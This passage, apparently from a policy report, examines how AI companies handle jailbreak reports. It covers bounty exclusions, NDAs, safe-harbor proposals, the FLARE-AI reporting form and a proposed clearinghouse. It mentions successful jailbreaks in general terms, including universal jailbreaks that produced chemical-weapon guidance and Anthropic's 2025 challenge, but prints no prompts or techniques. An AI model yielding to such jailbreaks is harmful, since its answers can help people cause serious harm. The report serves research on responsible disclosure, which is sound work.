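Eleven policies is a small number, and a company that excludes jailbreaks from one program may accept them in another. In fact, Piao and colleagues count Google, Meta and Anthropic among nine "active supporters" of AI vulnerability reports. The study also predates Anthropic's cyber channel. Its most useful finding may be the reasons companies gave for excluding AI flaws. Eight said the flaws had too little demonstrable impact, seven considered the behavior expected, five said it couldn't be reproduced reliably, and two said it couldn't be patched.

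Google's policy rejects jailbreaks on the grounds that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that fully preventing it may be infeasible. The first reason holds when a user gets a chatbot to swear at them, but not when a jailbreak helps someone build a weapon, because the people who would be harmed are not in the session.

Google's second, stronger reason is that these problems need long-term work across several disciplines, and it relies on feedback tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The Fable 5 episode partly supports both sides. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, but it blocked the reported technique within weeks, so a report can still be useful even if the developer never has a complete fix.

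When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback tools, they could click "thumbs down" and label an answer as unsafe, but they got no acknowledgment and had nowhere to describe the method that produced it. A separate form for legal complaints included a warning that submitting it did not guarantee any action. These tools may be good enough for reporting a single offensive answer, but a developer can't do much about a universal jailbreak without knowing how it works.

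xAI tells finders to email model problems to its safety team. Barton-Cooper did this in October 2025, reporting a universal jailbreak with screenshots of several extremely harmful answers. One showed step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, which he had redacted. He says he received only an automated reply. This is one person's account of one report, and xAI may have acted on it without telling him, but a finder who hears nothing can't know whether it is safe to publish.

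Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits may partly explain xAI's silence, because a documented warning could later help a plaintiff show that the developer was negligent. They have no direct evidence for this, and an understaffed safety team would explain the silence just as well.

### Are the NDAs justified?

Developers have good reasons to require an NDA until they have fixed a jailbreak. An NDA gives the company a legal remedy if a participant posts a working prompt, and makes it easier to let outsiders test safeguards before release, as Anthropic did in 2025.

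Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that early publication could help people who want to cause serious harm. They object that the NDAs cover too much and never expire. Once the company has fixed a weakness, the NDA mostly protects the company's reputation, but the participant still can't tell anyone that the weakness existed. Policymakers and users therefore can't find out how often safeguards fail or how long repairs take.

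The companies' best reply is probably that fixes for jailbreaks are often incomplete, so even a general description could help someone find a variant that still works. This is a reason to keep the exact prompts secret for longer, but a weak reason to hide the fact that someone got past the safeguards.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower NDA. It would keep harmful answers and full prompts confidential, but participants could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They could also tell governments and any other developer whose models were affected. This would preserve most of the broader NDA's security benefit. The set period matters most, because without it a company could postpone publication indefinitely by never declaring the jailbreak fixed.

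The critics also object that companies grade the reports themselves. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside attacks, so they have a reason to underrate the attacks that succeed. Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, finds that developers listen to its reports but dispute their severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards. At DEF CON in 2024, a participant could at least argue with the vendor's panel in person. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent expert to hear appeals in the bounty programs and companies to publish how often they overrule the expert.

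They don't document a case in which a company knowingly underrated a report, and at least one company has admitted that its defenses were beaten. In February 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long public challenge with 339 participants. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the company paid four teams a total of $55,000, and one of them had passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak. HackerOne also named the general types of technique that worked. But the target was a demonstration system, and admitting the same about a product with paying customers would be more embarrassing.

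NDAs may also drive away the people the companies want to recruit. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign one just to tell a company what is wrong with it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a forum user who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but thought an NDA was a lot to ask. They also say that many jailbreakers simply post their findings on X. Nobody seems to have measured how many people the NDAs deter, but anyone who posts a working jailbreak instead of reporting it causes the public disclosure that the NDA is meant to prevent.

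Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in this dispute because both test models, and looser rules on publication would benefit people who do this work. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety nonprofit MATS, has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models. FAR.AI tests models for developers, including OpenAI, before release. Five days before the essay appeared, it launched a public ranking of four leading models by how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak them (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). But their work also gives them firsthand knowledge of the reporting channels, and the NDA wording they quote matches OpenAI's program page.

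An organization with enough standing can avoid the NDAs by setting its own rules. Transluce, an AI evaluator, commits in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to giving developers advance notice of universal jailbreaks and other severe weaknesses, but keeps the freedom to publish. A student team could adopt the same policy, but developers would have less reason to answer the team's emails.

### What the companies ask of others

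When OpenAI finds flaws in other people's software, it allows itself more freedom to publish than it gives its bounty participants. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), it first reports a vulnerability privately. It doesn't commit to a timetable, and it usually publishes only with the vendor's consent. But it may publish without consent if the vendor doesn't respond or is slow to act, if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, or if the public interest requires it. It may also pass the information to government agencies and coordinators such as CERT/CC.

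OpenAI reserves the right to publish a flaw it finds in a vendor's product even if the vendor disagrees about how severe the flaw is or how to patch it. The published terms of OpenAI's biology bounty give participants no such right if OpenAI dismisses their report. OpenAI also generally stays out of other companies' bug bounty programs, so it avoids any NDAs they require.

Part of this difference is reasonable, since a jailbreak that yields biological weapons advice may be more dangerous than an ordinary software bug and harder to fix. OpenAI could still let participants take a disputed report to a government agency, as OpenAI itself may do.

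The contrast is sharper at Anthropic because it sets deadlines for others. On November 16, 2026, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the time the company gives other software makers before publishing from 90 days to 30 for high-severity and critical vulnerabilities, and to 45 for all others. Anthropic generally doesn't apply this policy to reports it receives from outside researchers. A participant in its weapons bounty, for example, needs the company's permission to mention a jailbreak even a year after Anthropic fixed it.

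## The 2024 safe harbor proposal and the shared reporting systems that followed

A finder can get into trouble before reporting anything, because the testing itself may break the company's rules. AI companies' usage policies usually prohibit trying to get harmful answers from their models. Breaking the usage policy also breaks the terms of service, so the company can close the account or sue. At DEF CON in 2023, the organizers' agreement with the companies protected participants from these penalties, but someone who tests a model at home has no such agreement.

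In March 2024, 23 researchers proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) that AI companies offer researchers a safe harbor. This is a promise not to sue researchers, or not to suspend their accounts, if they test in good faith and follow set rules. The paper began by comparing how seven companies treated such researchers.

| Company | Safe harbor in early 2024 | Explains its enforcement decisions | Offers an appeal | Known suspensions of researchers |
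|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security and academic safety research | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only | No | No | Yes |
| Meta | Security research only | No | No | None reported |
| Google | None listed | Partly | No | None reported |
| Inflection | None | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | Allows stress tests, with conditions | No | No | None reported |

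OpenAI added academic safety research to its safe harbor after reading an early draft of the paper. The scope of this addition remained unclear, and OpenAI did not reply when the researchers emailed to ask about exemptions from its usage policy. Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so their safe harbors offered little protection to someone whose findings embarrassed the company.

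Longpre and colleagues withheld the details of most suspensions to protect the researchers' anonymity. They describe one case, that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper who investigated whether Midjourney's image generator plagiarizes. Midjourney suspended his account repeatedly, without warning or explanation. A suspension can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and opening a new account is difficult if the company has also banned their credit card and email address.

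This is weak evidence of how often suspensions happen, because it comes mostly from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues and leaves out anyone who was too worried to start testing. The paper also doesn't document a lawsuit against anyone for red teaming a model. The closest example is OpenAI's attempt to get a New York Times copyright suit dismissed partly by alleging that the newspaper's tests of ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

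Fear of company action can change what researchers do, even if companies rarely act. According to Longpre and colleagues, some researchers study milder attacks than they otherwise would, or share their findings only with close contacts. Many work on Meta's Llama models because they can download them and so have no account to lose.

### Protection from lawsuits

The proposed legal safe harbor mainly concerns two US laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorization. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, which can include software.

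A company that adopted the proposal would promise not to sue good-faith researchers under either law. It would also waive any terms of service that forbid the research, and if someone else sued the researcher, it would make it known that the work was done in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider it most important that the company not be the sole judge of good faith.

A company can't promise that prosecutors won't charge a researcher. Some images are illegal to generate for any reason, so Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue guidance and, where appropriate, create their own safe harbors.

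### Protection from account suspension

A researcher who is protected from lawsuits can still lose the account their work depends on. Under the technical safe harbor, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize good-faith researchers' accounts. Identifying those researchers is difficult because someone testing whether a model gives weapons advice may type the same prompts as someone who wants that advice.

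Longpre and colleagues suggest letting trusted outside organizations vouch for researchers. These could be universities, nonprofits or partners of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that gives researchers access to computing and data. Each organization would get its own access keys, decide which researchers could use them and answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who study Meta's social media data.

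A company that didn't want to give up this much control could offer appeals instead. Researchers would register a project in advance, listing their affiliation, the sensitive topics they planned to test and a timeline. If the company's systems flagged an account, staff would check for a matching registration and could suspend the account if they found none. A registered researcher who was suspended anyway could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get a decision within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

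Either system would suit a university lab better than a hackathon team, which may not choose its target until the event starts and has no institution backing it. But the organizer could register the whole event and take responsibility for the teams.

In return for both protections, researchers would accept several duties:

- Test only the systems that the company has put in scope.
- Report vulnerabilities promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.
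- Avoid disrupting systems, destroying data or harming other users.
- Stop testing if other people's private data appear, report the problem immediately and delete all copies.

The 90-day period comes from software and has problems when applied to models. But an agreed period at least gives finders a date when they can publish, which the weapons bounties don't offer.

### Could bad actors use the safe harbor?

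Longpre and colleagues argue that the protection would depend on what people did, which the company or a court could examine afterward, so someone caught asking for weapons instructions could not get it just by claiming to be a researcher. Someone who never reported the jailbreak, or who sold it, would have broken the rules and lost the protection, and anything already illegal would stay illegal.

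This works well for lawsuits, because a court has time to look at the evidence. It works less well for account suspensions. If a company hesitates to suspend a dangerous user, that user may have the instructions before any review begins. Advance registration and vouching reduce this risk, but they exclude many of the independent jailbreakers the proposal is meant to help. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal needs more engagement with counterarguments and more evidence about the trade-offs.

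### The open letter and the copyright ruling

The researchers released an open letter with the paper, and more than 300 people had signed it by the time ETCentric published *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools*. The letter, as quoted in DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024), asked companies for a legal safe harbor and for independent reviewers to handle researchers' applications for access.

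Some of the researchers also took the idea to US policymakers. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) pointed out that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but doesn't yet do the same for AI safety research. Almost a year after the letter, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection.

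In 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned the US Copyright Office for an exemption from Section 1201 that would let researchers get around access controls on generative AI systems to study bias. The proposal the office considered also covered research on sexually explicit and copyright-infringing outputs. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office.

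Opponents argued that the wording was too broad and could even cover Blu-ray players, and that supporters hadn't explained which technical locks researchers would need to get around, according to the ruling in the Federal Register (2024). The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Copyright Office on these requests, supported an exemption. It thought Section 1201 didn't apply to most of the research but that certain prompts might violate it, and it believed academics who said the law had discouraged their work.

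In October 2024, the Librarian followed the Register's advice and denied the request. The Register found that researchers' problems came from the companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. The Copyright Office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, told reporters that the obstacles came from terms of service and safety guidelines, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

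The Register was probably right that an exemption would have done little for most finders, because companies could still have closed their accounts. But the denial leaves some doubt about whether a jailbreak prompt can ever violate Section 1201. The Librarian urged Congress to consider the issue, and supporters can petition again in the next three-year round.

### HackerOne's safe harbor

Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". For instance, a researcher who gets a chatbot to give dangerous advice may not have found a security flaw in the usual sense.

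HackerOne (2026) announced standard terms for good-faith AI research in January. A company that adopts them agrees to treat the research as authorized and not to take legal action over it. The company also grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports the researcher if a third party makes a legal claim. These commitments cover only AI systems that the company owns or controls.

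These terms include much of the legal protection proposed in 2024. They cover attempts to bypass a model's safety measures. HackerOne's guide to the terms states that a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith. A company also can't withdraw the protection retroactively.

They do less about suspensions. The guide includes no appeals process for researchers who lose their accounts. Adoption is also voluntary. New HackerOne programs include its older safe harbor for conventional security research by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Neither HackerOne's announcement nor CyberScoop's article names a company that had opted in.

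Adopting the safe harbor terms doesn't change what a company's security program covers. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still warned that safe harbors may not clearly protect people who report jailbreaks, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from these programs. A finder should check both the safe harbor and the program's scope before testing.

### The 2025 proposal for shared reporting

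A safe harbor protects the finder but doesn't get the report to everyone who needs it. *Position: In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. Its larger group of 34 authors included people from Google, Microsoft, HackerOne and the Software Engineering Institute, so the proposal had input from organizations that receive reports as well as from researchers who write them.

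Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* proposed a standard flaw report, to go with common rules of engagement for testers. The finder would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy it violates. For a bad answer, the finder should also measure how often it appears. The judges at DEF CON in 2024 had asked for this kind of evidence, and a company that gets it in the first message can skip several rounds of questions.

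The 2025 proposal also asks companies to run disclosure programs that cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security. It says finders should be able to report anonymously and stay in touch while the company reproduces and fixes the flaw, which is hard to do through an ordinary company email address. The safe harbor would apply unless there was evidence that the finder had broken the rules, so finders wouldn't have to prove good faith first.

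The paper proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center for flaws that transfer between models. The center would pass reports to the affected developers, companies that host the models or build apps on them, data suppliers and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, it would set the publication date and consider requests for more time.

Someone needs to set a common publication date because companies fix their models at different speeds. If the fastest company lets the finder publish as soon as its own model is safe, attackers can use the jailbreak on the other companies' models. But waiting for the slowest company could delay publication indefinitely. The center would therefore need the authority to refuse an extension, which would depend on whether companies had agreed to its rules.

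### FLARE-AI

Several of the same researchers then built FLARE-AI, the shared reporting form, and released it in July 2026. Before building it, Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, from companies, government bodies and independent databases. Only three let finders stay anonymous, nine offered a route to public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organizations.

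The forms also differed in length. One of OpenAI's had seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Organizations that receive reports said they urgently need to know whether a finder has published the flaw or is about to, but only CERT/CC's and Google's forms included a question about this.

The FLARE-AI team consulted 49 experts at 32 organizations between June and August 2025. People who find flaws wanted a short form, but those who process reports wanted more detail. The FLARE-AI form has up to 30 fields, depending on the type of flaw, but requires only six: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact and the time. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and the team fixed the parts that confused them.

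#### Reporting a transferable jailbreak

Suppose a hackathon team finds a jailbreak that works on three companies' models. The team first answers three yes-or-no questions on the reporting form: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If only the second answer is yes, the report counts as a vulnerability report, and the form adds questions about how an attacker could use the flaw.

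The team then selects the three models, and the form shows the company policies that the jailbreak may violate. The team describes the jailbreak, adds steps to reproduce it and states when it plans to publish. The team can stop here and download the report, since FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default.

If the team wants to send the report, FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the team's answers. These would probably include the three developers and CERT/CC, and perhaps a public database of AI flaws. The software then sends a copy to each recipient the team chooses, in a format that the recipient's systems can process. It is designed to give developers the full technical details but public databases only public information, which matters here because publishing the prompts would end the embargo.

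The team has now written one report instead of four, and all three companies hear about the jailbreak at about the same time. But the team still needs to agree on a publication date, either with each company or through CERT/CC. FLARE-AI also can't make a company accept a report that the company's policy excludes, so a developer that ignores jailbreak reports sent by email could ignore this one too.

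It is too early to know whether the tool leads people to report more flaws or companies to handle them faster. Longpre and colleagues leave those measurements to future research.

#### Why child sexual abuse material is kept out

If the team answers yes to the question about child sexual abuse material, FLARE-AI stops the form and directs the team to the appropriate authorities. Even AI-generated images of this kind can be illegal to possess or send, so a form that accepted screenshots could expose the finder to prosecution and send illegal images to every recipient on the list.

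Child safety organizations suggested a compromise in which finders would send the evidence to a specialist body, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the US, and submit a separate report to FLARE-AI that named the model but left out the material. FLARE-AI blocks these reports completely, which is safer for finders but means developers have to learn about the problem some other way.

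### The clearinghouse proposal

FLARE-AI delivers reports but doesn't judge them, pay for them or decide when finders may publish. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed an independent clearinghouse that would do all three.

The clearinghouse would accept jailbreak reports all year from anyone who passed an identity check and signed a limited NDA. Its staff would grade the reports on a common scale, with help from outside specialists. They would then notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable fix. Once the embargo ended, finders could publish under their own names and collect a bounty funded by the companies. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks it had received for each model, how serious they were and how long the fixes took.

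This would solve several problems with the companies' own programs. Companies would no longer grade reports about their own products, and finders could warn other developers without asking permission. The published repair times would also put some pressure on slow companies. However, the identity checks rule out the anonymous reporting that the 2025 proposal called for.

A more serious worry, raised by Longpre and colleagues, is that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not keeping reports, but a clearinghouse would have to keep them while it graded them and waited for fixes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want the clearinghouse to host shared data that companies could use to train their defenses. One break-in could therefore expose working jailbreaks for every major model. The clearinghouse could limit the damage by deleting each prompt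 after its flaw was fixed, but then nobody could use the prompt to check whether the flaw returned in a later version.

The clearinghouse would also need companies' cooperation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge that even FLARE-AI depends on developers choosing to engage with it. A company that disliked its grades could leave the clearinghouse and stop paying into the bounty fund, so staff might hesitate to grade a large contributor harshly. Companies can also already get some of the security benefit without the public statistics by sharing information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, which has brokered an agreement among its members.

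Fear of lawsuits may explain xAI's silence, and it could also keep companies out of a clearinghouse, since every report would add to the written record of what they knew. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting their models' risks for this reason.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies care about liability. They cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm caused by frontier AI. OpenAI backed away from the bill after public criticism.

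The same fear could make a clearinghouse more effective once it existed. The clearinghouse would record when each company received a report, whether or not the company replied, so ignoring a report would become riskier than fixing the flaw. Limiting liability broadly, as SB 3444 would, might make companies more willing to receive reports, but it would also make ignoring them less risky.
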